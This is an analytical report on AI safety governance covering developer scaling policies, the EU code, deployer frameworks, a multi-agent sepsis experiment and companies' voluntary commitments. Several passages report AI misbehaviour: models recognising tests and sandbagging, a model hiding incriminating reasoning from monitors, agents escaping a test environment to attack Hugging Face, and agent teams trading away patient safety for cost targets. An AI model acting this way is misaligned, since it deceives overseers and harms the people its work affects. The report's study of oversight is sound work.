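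What Anthropic does at a threshold depends partly on its rivals. Its policy separates the protections it plans to put in place whatever others do from more ambitious ones it recommends for the whole industry. For example, it recommends that once AI research is automated, every frontier developer be able to show that even a team backed by a powerful state could not use or steal its models to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic does not promise to meet that standard alone, arguing that if a careful developer paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that the policy's first version promised a pause if the company could not protect a model adequately.

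OpenAI has a more limited exception. If a competitor releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own, but only if doing so does not meaningfully increase overall risk. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the competitor. Both companies' exceptions address a real problem, since one company's restraint protects people less when the same help is available elsewhere. But they make the protection harder for outsiders to predict.

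Outside review is meant to make up for some of this discretion. Anthropic publishes long risk reports. Its August *Risk Report* (2026) includes a claim-by-claim argument that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe through sabotage, and a review of that argument by Claude itself. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, can request an external review of such a report and must approve the reviewers.

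In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR would have access much like an employee's. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, the six-member team cannot see customer data or the models' architecture. Anthropic cannot veto the team's findings, but it can remove narrowly defined details, and METR may publicly dispute the removals. Other evaluators start with less access and need permission to publish.

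OpenAI followed in November, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* lists its four evaluators as METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage that pre-release testing would miss. CNA reports that experts worry about both arrangements because the companies choose their own reviewers.

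### The European code and the Hiroshima code

The Safety and Security chapter of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice turns similar steps into ten commitments. Independent experts drafted the code, and the European Commission published it in July 2025. The chapter applies only to models with "systemic risk", which under the AI Act normally means those trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

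Signatories to the EU code must always assess four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of human control; and harmful manipulation. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* sets risk tiers for each of them. OpenAI (2026) published it in May to explain how its practices fit the code and California's law, while keeping the Preparedness Framework as the basis of its approach. OpenAI had removed persuasion from the Preparedness Framework a year earlier, so the code's requirement to assess manipulation has widened the list of risks for which the company sets tiers.

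A signatory must define measurable risk tiers based mainly on a model's abilities, including at least one tier that the model has not yet reached, and explain in advance how it will use these tiers to decide whether a risk is acceptable. The decision must include a safety margin in case the model improves after testing, the tests missed some of its abilities, or the safeguards work less well than expected. If the risk is not acceptable, the signatory must take appropriate steps, such as restricting the model, withdrawing it or not releasing it.

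Suppose a company's unacceptable tier begins when a model can complete 50% of a set of attack tasks, and a new model completes 40%. If better tools typically add 5 points after release and the testers think they may have missed another 10, the company should treat the result as 55% and act as if the model had reached the tier. Under the code, each company chooses its own tiers and margins, so two signatories could comply and still accept quite different risks.

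The code's procedural requirements are firmer. Before putting a model on the EU market, a company must send the Commission's AI Office a report on the model's risks and safeguards. It must generally also bring in independent evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company has searched for a qualified evaluator and can't find one. It must report serious incidents by fixed deadlines, which range from two days for major disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for serious harm to someone's health.

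Strictly, the AI Act gives a "presumption of conformity" to companies that follow formal European standards, which means that regulators treat them as compliant unless they find otherwise. People often use the term loosely for the benefit of signing the code. Until the standards exist, companies may use the code to demonstrate compliance, but the code states that following it is not conclusive evidence. Signing still saves a company from having to devise and defend another method.

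By August 2025, the code's signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act.

The G7's Hiroshima code of conduct, from October 2023, is broader but looser than the EU's safety chapter. Its eleven actions include managing risks throughout a system's life and reporting its limitations. Unlike the EU chapter, they also cover labelling AI-generated content, protecting personal data and directing research towards problems such as climate change. But the Hiroshima code has no risk tiers or criteria for acceptable risk, and compliance is voluntary.

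Companies can describe their safety practices through a reporting scheme run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. In the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, OpenAI describes how more than 100 outside testers, who together spoke 45 languages, looked for faults in GPT-4o, a 2024 model. Such descriptions help outsiders compare methods. The EU code goes further and requires companies to set out beforehand how they will decide that a risk is too high.

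### What experts agree on

Many of these practices had wide support among specialists before they became part of a code. In 2023, Jonas Schuett and colleagues invited 92 experts from AGI laboratories, universities and civil society to respond to a survey, *Towards Best Practices in AGI Safety and Governance*. The 51 who replied rated 50 statements about what laboratories should do, and on average they agreed with every one. Ninety-eight percent agreed that laboratories should assess risks before deployment, test for dangerous abilities, commission outside audits, restrict unsafe uses and have people attack their models to find weaknesses.

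Support for those five practices does not depend much on who failed to reply. If 50 of the 51 respondents agreed and the 41 people who did not reply all disagreed, 54% of those invited would still be in favour. The choice of whom to invite is a bigger limitation, because the researchers picked leading experts in a field where people often work together and read the same papers.

For *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (December 2024), Risto Uuk and colleagues asked 76 experts how effective and technically feasible 27 measures from earlier research would be. The experts' specialities included AI safety, critical infrastructure, democratic processes, weapons and discrimination. Three measures did best: reporting incidents and sharing security information, outside audits before deployment, and risk assessments before deployment. More than 60% of the experts rated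 each of these as effective in all four risk areas the study covered, and more than 40% included each in their preferred combination of measures.

Agreement like this is good evidence that a practice is reasonable and that specialists see no obvious reason why it would backfire. It also helps a company choose where to start. However, it does not show how much harm a practice prevents, which a developer needs to know to decide whether an expensive practice is worthwhile. Neither survey compared companies that used a practice with companies that did not. Experts can also overlook the same problem. Two of the three favourite measures in the 2024 study are timed for deployment, which is too late for an incident during testing such as the attack on Hugging Face.

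Replaying a real incident provides better evidence. OpenAI replayed the attack and concluded that the safeguards it already used in its public products would have prevented it, but the agents had been running without them. This is OpenAI's assessment of its own safeguards, and a safeguard that would have stopped one attack may not stop a different one.

### When a test misses an ability

Tests are better at showing that a model has an ability than that it lacks one, because a model may fail only because the tester asked in the wrong way. In its 2024 review, Anthropic admitted that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model try several times and keeping its best answer. A model that completes a dangerous task in 5% of attempts will usually fail a single trial, but it has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 attempts.

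This matters more as a model gets closer to a threshold. In February 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached its threshold for AI research. But it said that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and depended on more subjective assessments than it would have liked.

Testing is even harder when a model can recognise a test. The model might behave well only because it has noticed the test, or it might deliberately perform badly, which researchers call sandbagging. Anthropic's August risk report lists as a limitation of its analysis that models may be aware of tests more often than the company believes. OpenAI found that Astra could sandbag without detection when pushed to evade monitoring. Astra also has more control than Sol over its written reasoning, which the monitors read, and is less likely to reveal incriminating information there.

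OpenAI replies that these results come mainly from tests in which it told the model to evade its monitors, and that Astra follows security restrictions more reliably than Sol when it has no such instructions. That is real evidence of better behaviour, but Astra's perfect record in the trials based on the Hugging Face attack could mean either that it isn't inclined to break the rules or that it detected the test. These explanations become harder to distinguish by behaviour alone as models become more capable.

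One response is to rely less on proving that a model is safe. OpenAI tightened security as soon as it could not rule out that Astra was Critical. Anthropic promised a report on the risk of sabotage for every new model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, whether or not the model has crossed the threshold. This works well while stronger safeguards are available. At the highest threshold, a developer that can't rule out danger may have no stronger safeguards to apply, and then its only cautious choice is to stop.

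Developers are also looking for evidence that does not depend on what a model writes. OpenAI's detectors examine activity inside the model, and Goodfire's researchers will study models during training. Apollo Research will assess whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against their developers and whether existing safeguards would detect this.

Containment offers protection even when the tests are wrong, because a model that can't reach the internet can't attack anyone through it. But a model that is very good at finding unknown flaws in well-protected software is also the most likely to find one in its own container. OpenAI warned in its 2025 framework that a model able to get around isolation and monitoring could undermine the company's ability to track and reduce every other risk.

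## What can the industries that use AI put in place?

A hospital or bank that buys an AI system decides which jobs the system does, what data it can reach, who checks its work and when to switch it off. The buyer can't change the model's weights and rarely knows much about how the developer trained it. Voluntary frameworks for organisations that use AI concentrate on the decisions these organisations can make, and recommend largely the same steps. There is much less evidence that these steps work, and some of the best comes from an experiment on teams of AI agents, not on companies.

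### Two general frameworks

Many American companies start from the *AI Risk Management Framework*, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, published in January 2023. Its four functions are "govern" (setting policies and responsibilities), "map" (working out where a system will operate and whom it could affect), "measure" (testing it) and "manage" (deciding which risks to deal with first and acting on them). A companion profile from July 2024 adds actions for generative AI. According to the reference page *NIST AI Risk Management Framework 1.0 + Generative AI Profile*, the framework has 72 subcategories and the profile covers 12 risks, including confabulation (confident false statements), leaks of private data and faults in suppliers' components.

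ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI, includes many of the same practices as NIST's framework. An organisation defines which of its activities the standard will apply to, assesses the risks and the effects on people, audits itself and corrects the faults it finds. Unlike with NIST's framework, a company can be certified to the ISO standard, so customers can ask to see its certificate.

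For an organisation that only uses AI, most of this comes down to seven steps:

| Step | What the organisation does | NIST function |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory | Lists every AI system it uses, including AI features inside other software | Govern |
| Named owner | Makes one person responsible for each system | Govern |
| Testing | Tries the system on its own tasks and data | Measure |
| Human review | Decides which outputs or actions need a person's approval | Map |
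| Logging | Records what the system received, produced and did | Measure |
| Incident reports | Gives staff and customers a way to report harm, and investigates | Manage |
| Withdrawal | Decides when to switch the system off, and keeps a fallback | Manage |

Neither framework specifies how accurate a system must be or how much harm is acceptable, so each organisation sets its own limits.

NIST is revising its AI risk management framework to fit the Trump administration's AI policy. In February, the American Bankers Association and eight other trade groups asked the government to keep the framework's core structure, according to ABA Banking Journal's *ABA, associations ask administration to retain AI risk management framework* (2026). They said it gives everyone a common language and companies have invested heavily in using it. Their letter shows that businesses find the framework workable,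 but they also praised it for being voluntary, so their support is little evidence of whether it prevents harm.

MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* describes NIST's plans to extend its cybersecurity guide to AI incidents, possibly with a separate part on misuse and malfunction. Hospitals need that part because a system can recommend the wrong dose without being hacked. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* describes ten practices that NIST and two security agencies have already issued, but these are for developers whose agents break the rules during training or evaluation.

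### Limits on agents

An agent can do damage without anyone acting on its advice, for example by deleting a database. Mondaq's *NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative* reports that NIST began an initiative on standards for agents in February, but Singapore already has detailed guidance. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), reached version 1.5 in May after feedback from more than 60 companies. Following it is voluntary, though Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* notes that organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do.

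IMDA recommends giving each agent its own identity, listing it in a central register and linking it to a responsible person or department. An agent should have no more access than the person it works for. Where possible, the organisation should enforce limits through the software around the agent instead of through its instructions. An agent told not to delete records might delete them anyway, while one without permission to delete them would first have to get round the access controls. OpenAI's agents got out of their test environment in July, so these limits still need monitoring.

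One of IMDA's case studies shows how to decide what an agent may do. Dayos, which sells automation software, scored each type of request to its own IT department by how bad a mistake would be, whether staff could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. The agent now handles about 60% of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer, and a reviewer audits a sample afterwards. For another 30%, it diagnoses the problem but needs an engineer's approval to fix it. It doesn't handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes.

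The Singaporean bank OCBC sets narrower limits for a more sensitive job. At its private-banking subsidiary, AI agents read tax filings and property documents, then draft a memo on where a customer's wealth came from. The agents can't start work by themselves or decide whether to accept the customer. Staff have to check and approve the memo.

Human approval offers little protection if reviewers approve everything. IMDA therefore suggests tracking how often reviewers reject or change an agent's actions and how long each review takes. If staff reject 1% of actions, but a careful second review of a random sample finds that 5% were wrong when the agent proposed them, the staff are catching at most a fifth of the mistakes. Without the second review, the 1% figure could also mean that the agent rarely makes mistakes.

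### A sepsis alert, step by step

In June, the Joint Commission (2026), a nonprofit that accredits US hospitals, launched a voluntary certification for the responsible use of AI. It covers governance, data management, risk and bias, monitoring, transparency, and training. In July, Hackensack Meridian Health, which runs 18 hospitals in New Jersey, became the first health system to earn it. The need is already large. *Hackensack Meridian 1st system to earn Joint Commission AI certification* (Becker's Hospital Review) cites a survey of 1,342 physicians in which 81% used AI in their practice, up from 38% in 2023.

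Suppose a hospital wants to buy software that reads patients' records and warns doctors of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It first adds the software to its inventory and chooses an owner. At the first certified health system, each proposed tool needs an executive sponsor, a case for its value and a risk assessment covering 12 areas, according to a consultancy that helps run the process (Biz New Orleans, *BENZAIT Powers Nation’s 1st Healthcare AI Certification*).

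The hospital then tests the alert on its own patients. The guidance behind the certification calls for such local validation, 24x7 reports, and a simple formula shows why:

share of alerts that are correct = s × p / [s × p + (1 − f) × (1 − p)]

Here, s is the share of sepsis cases that the software catches, f is the share of other patients for whom it correctly raises no alert, and p is the share of patients who have sepsis. If s and f are both 90%, about 74% of alerts are correct in an intensive care unit where 24% of patients have sepsis. On a ward where only 5% have it, about 32% of alerts are correct. Doctors on that ward would see about two false alarms for every real one and might start ignoring all alerts.

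A trial in which the software records alerts without showing them to doctors would safely measure its detection rate for sepsis, but it needs enough patients. A thousand patients on the ward would include only about 50 with sepsis. If the software caught 45 of them, its true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 79% to 96%.

Once the alert is in use, a doctor decides on each treatment. The hospital logs the software version, the alert, the doctor's decision and what happened to the patient, so it can investigate missed cases. Certified organisations need processes for monitoring quality and voluntarily reporting safety events, according to TechTarget's *Inside Hackensack Meridian's first-in-nation Joint Commission AI certification*. The hospital should also decide in advance when to withdraw the software, for example if it catches fewer than 80% of the next 100 cases. Nurses would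 then go back to screening patients themselves, so they need to keep practising.

The certificate confirms that a hospital has procedures like these. It does not certify AI products, and the law firm Hooper Lundy & Bookman (2026) points out that it does not establish whether a particular use is appropriate. A certified hospital could still buy a poor sepsis alert, although good procedures should help it discover the problem sooner.

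### When everyone assumes someone else will check

Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, gave a similar job to AI agents. Either one agent or a team had to write a program that decided which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. Each team had one manager and eight coders, all running on the same model. The instructions were to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge cost $500.

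Meeting both goals was impossible. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so a program had to treat at least 27 people to meet one goal. Even if it discharged everyone else, the average cost would be $1,445, which was too high to meet the other. The experiment therefore tested which goal the agents would give up.

Teams usually sacrificed safety more than single agents did. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the team's program caught 59 percentage points fewer of the sepsis cases than the single agent's program. The table shows average improvements over an ordinary team across five Claude models, and how much of each improvement came from agents testing the whole program, discovering harm and trying to fix it.

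| Arrangement | Improvement in sepsis cases caught (percentage points) | Share explained by testing, discovering and fixing |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24 | 84% |
| Team with group chat | 12.5 (not statistically significant) | 74% |
| Team with a safety lead | 26 | 76% |
| Team with a safety document | 15 | 6% |
| Team with both a lead and a document | 32 | 62% |

The researchers call the cause diffusion of responsibility. Coders kept to their own part of the program, often did not test the whole, and were less likely to fix a harm when they found one. The safety lead was one of the coders, responsible for the finished system and authorized to change anyone's code. Having agents review one another's work did not reliably help, even with instructions to look for safety problems.

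Neither the lead nor the document was reliable alone. The lead worked unevenly with two of the models. The document did not make agents test more or find more problems, though it seems to have made their decisions more cautious. Using both was most reliable in this task and in a second one, where agents built a news recommender that had to balance views against misinformation. Even with both, one model's team remained 8 points less safe than its single agent in the second task.

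These results have limits. The sepsis score counts only the cases caught, so a program that treated everyone would get a perfect score at $4,000 per patient. The researchers tested only Claude models, and in the news task the agents' testing and fixing consistently explained the gap for only one model. However, *AI Organizations Are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) had already found across 12 tasks that teams met business goals better than single agents but were less aligned.

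An organisation should therefore test a team of agents as a team. Mythos Preview had the largest gap of any model in the sepsis task and the smallest, 3 points, in the news task, so a good result on one task does not guarantee a good result on another. The experiment also suggests that a named owner needs authority as well as responsibility. People diffuse responsibility too, and a hospital executive who is officially responsible for an AI system but can't suspend it lacks the authority that the safety lead had.

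### Schools with little to go on

In September, the two largest US school districts restricted students' use of generative AI. New York City banned it in elementary and middle schools, and Los Angeles announced a moratorium for all students, according to Education Week's *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything. Can School Districts Really Ban It?* (2026). Two months later, a Stanford review found that only 52 of 1,686 papers on AI in education, about 3%, could test cause and effect. Education Week's *Is AI Good or Bad for Learning?* (2026) reports that students generally learned more when AI gave them explanations or practice than when it did the work for them, but neither use helped consistently.

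This evidence justifies caution about letting a chatbot write a child's essays. It gives weaker support for a ban that also covers explanations and practice, though a district may reasonably doubt that it can allow one use and prevent the other. A temporary ban is fairly easy to reverse. Its main hidden drawback is that if no students use AI at school, the district learns nothing about which uses help students.

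A district could instead keep the general restriction and let randomly chosen classes use a tutoring tool. A trial that assigns students individually needs about 1,600 in each group to detect a modest improvement of a tenth of a standard deviation in test scores. A trial that assigns whole classes needs more, because classmates tend to get similar results. With classes of 25 and a fifth of the variation in scores lying between classes, the number rises by a factor of 5.8 (1 + 24 × 0.2), to about 9,300 students, or roughly 370 classes, in each group. That is too many for a single school but feasible for districts as large as these.

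### Writing benefit into a code

If a code only limits harm, an organisation can comply by using no AI at all. To promote benefit as well, a code can start by widening access to AI. In *Can certification help solve healthcare’s AI governance gap?* (Olsen, 2026), the Joint Commission's leaders say their certification should work for small rural clinics as well as major health systems. A clinic with no data scientists can't design its own risk assessment, so the Coalition for Health AI, which wrote the underlying guidance with the Joint Commission, has published playbooks on assessing risks and overseeing vendors. A code could also require large hospitals to share the results of their AI tests with small ones.

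Shared evaluation data would help even large hospitals. If 20 hospitals each contributed 50 sepsis cases and the alert caught 90% of the total, the plausible range for its detection rate would narrow from 79–96% with one hospital's 50 cases to 88–92% with all 1,000. The average could hide poor performance at one hospital, so each would still need a local check. Developers must not see the cases in advance. To prevent this, NIST keeps the data hidden in a testing programme it launched in July. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes a draft method for organisations to build their own tests.

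Buyers can also write safeguards into their contracts. Hackensack Meridian lets vendors use patient data for their own benefit only if they show how sharing it would improve its patients' care. IMDA advises buyers to ask vendors for logs of an agent's actions and tightly limited access keys. If a vendor can't provide them, it advises buyers to choose another product or restrict the agent. A small clinic has little power to insist on such terms alone, but a vendor would find it harder to refuse if every hospital following the same code asked for them.

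Industries can set outcome targets that define what the AI is for. The consultancy BENZAIT tracks the returns on its client's AI tools, but a tool can save money without helping patients. A hospital could instead aim to shorten the time between the first signs of sepsis and treatment, with a limit on unnecessary treatment so that doctors don't meet the target by treating everyone. It should check against past records that both targets can be met together. The agents in the sepsis experiment had two incompatible goals, and the teams often resolved the conflict by missing more cases.

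### Is it just paperwork?

Codes about process can reward good records more than good results. BENZAIT assembled evidence for each of the Joint Commission's standards, and it plans to sell software for documenting decisions about AI. A hospital could keep excellent records even if its doctors ignore its sepsis alert. The agent experiment supports this objection, because a safety document alone did not lead agents to test more or find more problems. It is also too early to know whether certification reduces harm to patients, since the first hospitals earned it only in July.

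BENZAIT's founder, Ralph Whalen, replies that his client's certification took three weeks but that the framework behind it had been in use for four years. Preparing for the review also changed some of the client's procedures, including what patients should be told about AI, how staff report safety problems and how the system reviews agents. This is a vendor's account of its own work, and new procedures don't necessarily improve care. But a hospital that keeps no logs can't tell whether the software missed a case or a doctor ignored the alert, so it needs some paperwork to learn from mistakes.

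Codes would be harder to satisfy with paperwork alone if auditors tested what staff do as well as reading their policies. An auditor could pick a patient at random and ask the hospital to trace every alert and decision about that patient, plant known errors in a review queue to see how many the reviewers catch, or ask the system's named owner to switch it off during a normal shift.

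## Do companies keep their voluntary commitments?

The leading AI developers have kept most of their promises to publish policies and test models, but by July 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause development if a model became too dangerous. No one knows whether any of these promises made an accident less likely, because no one has compared outcomes at companies that made them with outcomes at similar companies that did not.

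### Marks for disclosure

In 2023, AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, including testing models before release and protecting model weights from theft. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) turned these into a detailed rubric and scored 16 companies on what they had made public. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple, which signed a year after the first companies, scored lowest, at 13%. The average was a little over 50%. The six highest scorers, all with at least 60%, were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that works on safety.

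Eleven of the 16 companies scored zero for protecting model weights. Some of them may have excellent security that they prefer not to describe, since a description could help a thief, but they would score the same as companies with no protection at all. The marking scheme can also be too generous, because a company can earn marks by announcing a test that is too easy to reveal any problems. The study attributes much of the problem to the commitments themselves. Their wording was often too vague to show what would satisfy them, and the White House set up no way to monitor what companies did.

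Promises about resources are even harder to check. In 2023, OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to a team working on how to control superhuman AI. Jan Leike, who led the team with Ilya Sutskever, resigned in May 2024 and complained that the team had been "struggling for compute", according to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*. OpenAI then closed the team and moved its work into other groups. Outsiders could not tell how much of the 20% the team had received.

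The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which 16 companies signed at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, are easier to assess because they set a deadline. Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. METR's list of published policies, first posted that month, includes eight companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, G42, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. Eight is a minimum, because METR did not compile the list to audit the Seoul promises. The signatories also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below their own thresholds, but counting published frameworks cannot show whether a company would keep that promise.

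The broadest scorecard is the *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from AI. The Institute gathered evidence on nine companies up to 3 June, using public documents and a survey that five of them answered. It sorted the evidence under 37 indicators in six domains. Seven experts then graded the companies in each domain, choosing how much weight to give each indicator. The final score is an average on the American grading scale, where an A is worth 4 points and an F is worth 0.

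| Company | Overall | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | B- | D+ | B+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | D+ | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C | D | B- |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | C- | F | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | D- | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | D- | F | D |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | F | D- |
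| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F | D- |

Z.ai and Mistral signed the voluntary commitments in Seoul. More than a year after the deadline, Z.ai had not published a framework, and the reviewers were still urging Mistral to publish a full one.

Every company's grade for information sharing was at least as high as its overall grade, and none got better than a D+ for existential safety, which covers plans for keeping control of very advanced AI. Companies seem to find it easier to describe their practices than to adopt good ones. The information-sharing grade also partly reflects the Institute's own priorities, because two of the grade's ten indicators are whether a company engaged with the Institute's survey and whether it endorsed an October 2025 statement on superintelligence that the Institute had organised.

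Small differences in the grades mean little. OpenAI got a C because its average score of 2.28 fell just short of the 2.3 needed for a C+. If one of the seven reviewers had marked it one step (0.3 points) higher in every domain, its average would have risen by about 0.04, enough for a C+.

eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) cautions that the scores do not certify how safely a model performs in use. The Institute ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment, partly for its broad set of tests. Weeks later, OpenAI's agents got out of one of those tests and attacked Hugging Face. A single incident doesn't discredit the index, and a company that tests more will also have more accidents during testing. But a good grade for assessing risk was evidently no guarantee that the assessment itself was safe.

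### The promise to halt

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, stated that it "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the company's safeguards fell behind its models, as quoted by PC Gamer. Anthropic removed this requirement in version 3.0, in February 2026. According to Firstpost, Anthropic attributed the decision to "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. It also described the new version as the product of more than two years' experience, with new measures to make its decisions more open and accountable.

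Many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely concluded that it had broken its word, Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. Some also concluded that no lab's safety commitments were worth anything. He asks why anyone else should make such a commitment if Anthropic can't. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers called the changes at all four companies a "moving goalpost" and urged Anthropic to reverse its own. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) describes the index as a sign that the voluntary system is weakening before governments have a lasting replacement.

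On the public record, Anthropic changed its promise to pause instead of breaking it. It had never announced a pause under the old rule, and the policy had always allowed revisions. But this is a weak defence, because a promise to pause matters only when pausing is expensive, and that is also when a company has the strongest reason to rewrite it.

Anthropic's argument about competition deserves more weight, and a simple model shows when it holds. Suppose four companies each have an independent 5% chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.95⁴, or 18.5%. If one company stops permanently, this falls to 1 − 0.95³, or 14.3%, so stopping alone removes most of the risk that the company was adding. The benefit disappears only if stopping raises the risk from each of the other three to about 6.6%, which might happen if customers and researchers moved to less careful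 companies. The safer the company that stops, the smaller the increase needed. If its own risk were only 1%, an increase from 5% to 5.3% at each of the others would cancel the benefit. Anthropic's case therefore depends on how much safer it is than its rivals, which outsiders find hardest to judge.

Companies have also held models back without having pledged to. In November 2026, Anthropic postponed training its next model by at least six weeks, to January, and assigned more than 100 additional employees to safety projects, according to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said no incident had prompted the delay. In October, OpenAI cancelled the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns, as The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak Of Confidential Data* notes. Such decisions may protect people as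 well as a promised pause would, but nobody could have relied on them in advance.

Anthropic has also met one of its newer goals early. The goal, due by January 2027, was an internal method for finding ways round its chemical and biological weapons filters that worked at least as well as the combined efforts of everyone in its bug bounty, a scheme that pays outsiders to report flaws. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company reached the goal on 6 October, based on a comparison that Anthropic ran and judged itself.

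A company can also fall short without knowing it. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic disclosed a gap in its filters that it had overlooked for eleven months. It then retroactively raised its rating of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). During those eleven months, a scorecard based on public documents would have given the company full marks for the filters.

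### Had Anthropic crossed its own threshold?

A closer call in the same report was whether automation had doubled Anthropic's rate of progress, which would cross the company's early-warning threshold for AI research. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* examined an earlier assessment of automated research, from February 2026. It found that Anthropic had relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, because its models had become too capable for most of the automated tests. Even if all 16 had agreed, that would be compatible with about 17% of a much larger staff disagreeing. METR (2026) judged that the earlier report did not adequately support its conclusion, and expected Anthropic to revise the public version.

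The August report covered models up to 15 July. Anthropic said publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a less certain private text, which gave a central estimate of just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two.

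METR read both versions. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, it agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. It calculated from the private report that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative to readers than "less than two".

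An estimate of 1.97 could easily be wrong by several tenths, so the chance that the true figure exceeds 2 is close to even. Anthropic had some reason to put that chance lower, and *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) notes that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations lean towards thinking the threshold had not been crossed by July. "Not yet" was therefore a defensible best guess, but Anthropic was wrong to state it without the doubt it had expressed in private.

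The company's position then changed quickly. Zinner traces the change through three versions of its prospectus, the document that tells investors about a company before it sells shares:

- On 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards.
- On 2 November, it added that this had already happened in the past, and that it might "imminently meet" the threshold.
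- On 10 November, it said that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones.

The policy allows this, because the threshold applies when Anthropic observes or expects a doubling. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) had already concluded from METR's findings that the company had passed the threshold. She works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. Investors can sue over misleading statements in a prospectus, which may help explain why the fullest account appeared there.

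It is too early to say whether Anthropic will keep the promises attached to the threshold. Its plans include recording all critical development work and using AI to search those records for suspicious behaviour by staff or models. The November filing said only that the company was "evaluating the implications" of having met the threshold.

Without METR's outside review, the public would not have known that the private report was less confident than the public one. But METR could report its disagreement more freely than the reasons for it. Anthropic could remove any non-public information, though METR could say that this had happened and whether its findings depended on what was removed. In its companion assessment of how fast Anthropic was moving, METR included a table of the evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers can see where evidence is missing, but they still have to trust METR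 about what that evidence shows.

The formal terms of a review don't determine how much a company removes. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, an October review of another part of the August report, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) accepted terms that let Anthropic veto publication, but Anthropic removed nothing. However, they had worked only from the internal report and described their review as fairly lightweight. The November work drew on much more sensitive data, and Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence. Deeper access may therefore improve the reviewers' judgement but make it harder for everyone else to check.

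Review also takes time. METR published its verdict 113 days after the date the verdict covered. METR estimates that the length of task AI can complete doubles in about that time, so Anthropic had probably already surpassed the models in the verdict by the time it was published.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Reviewers need employees who are free to talk to them. In early October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the company's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. The investigators had worked in OpenAI's offices for six days.

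OpenAI says an internal investigation found that the three had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It called this a breach of trust and denied that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out, according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* reports that OpenAI also said the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside group. OpenAI has not said publicly what the information was.

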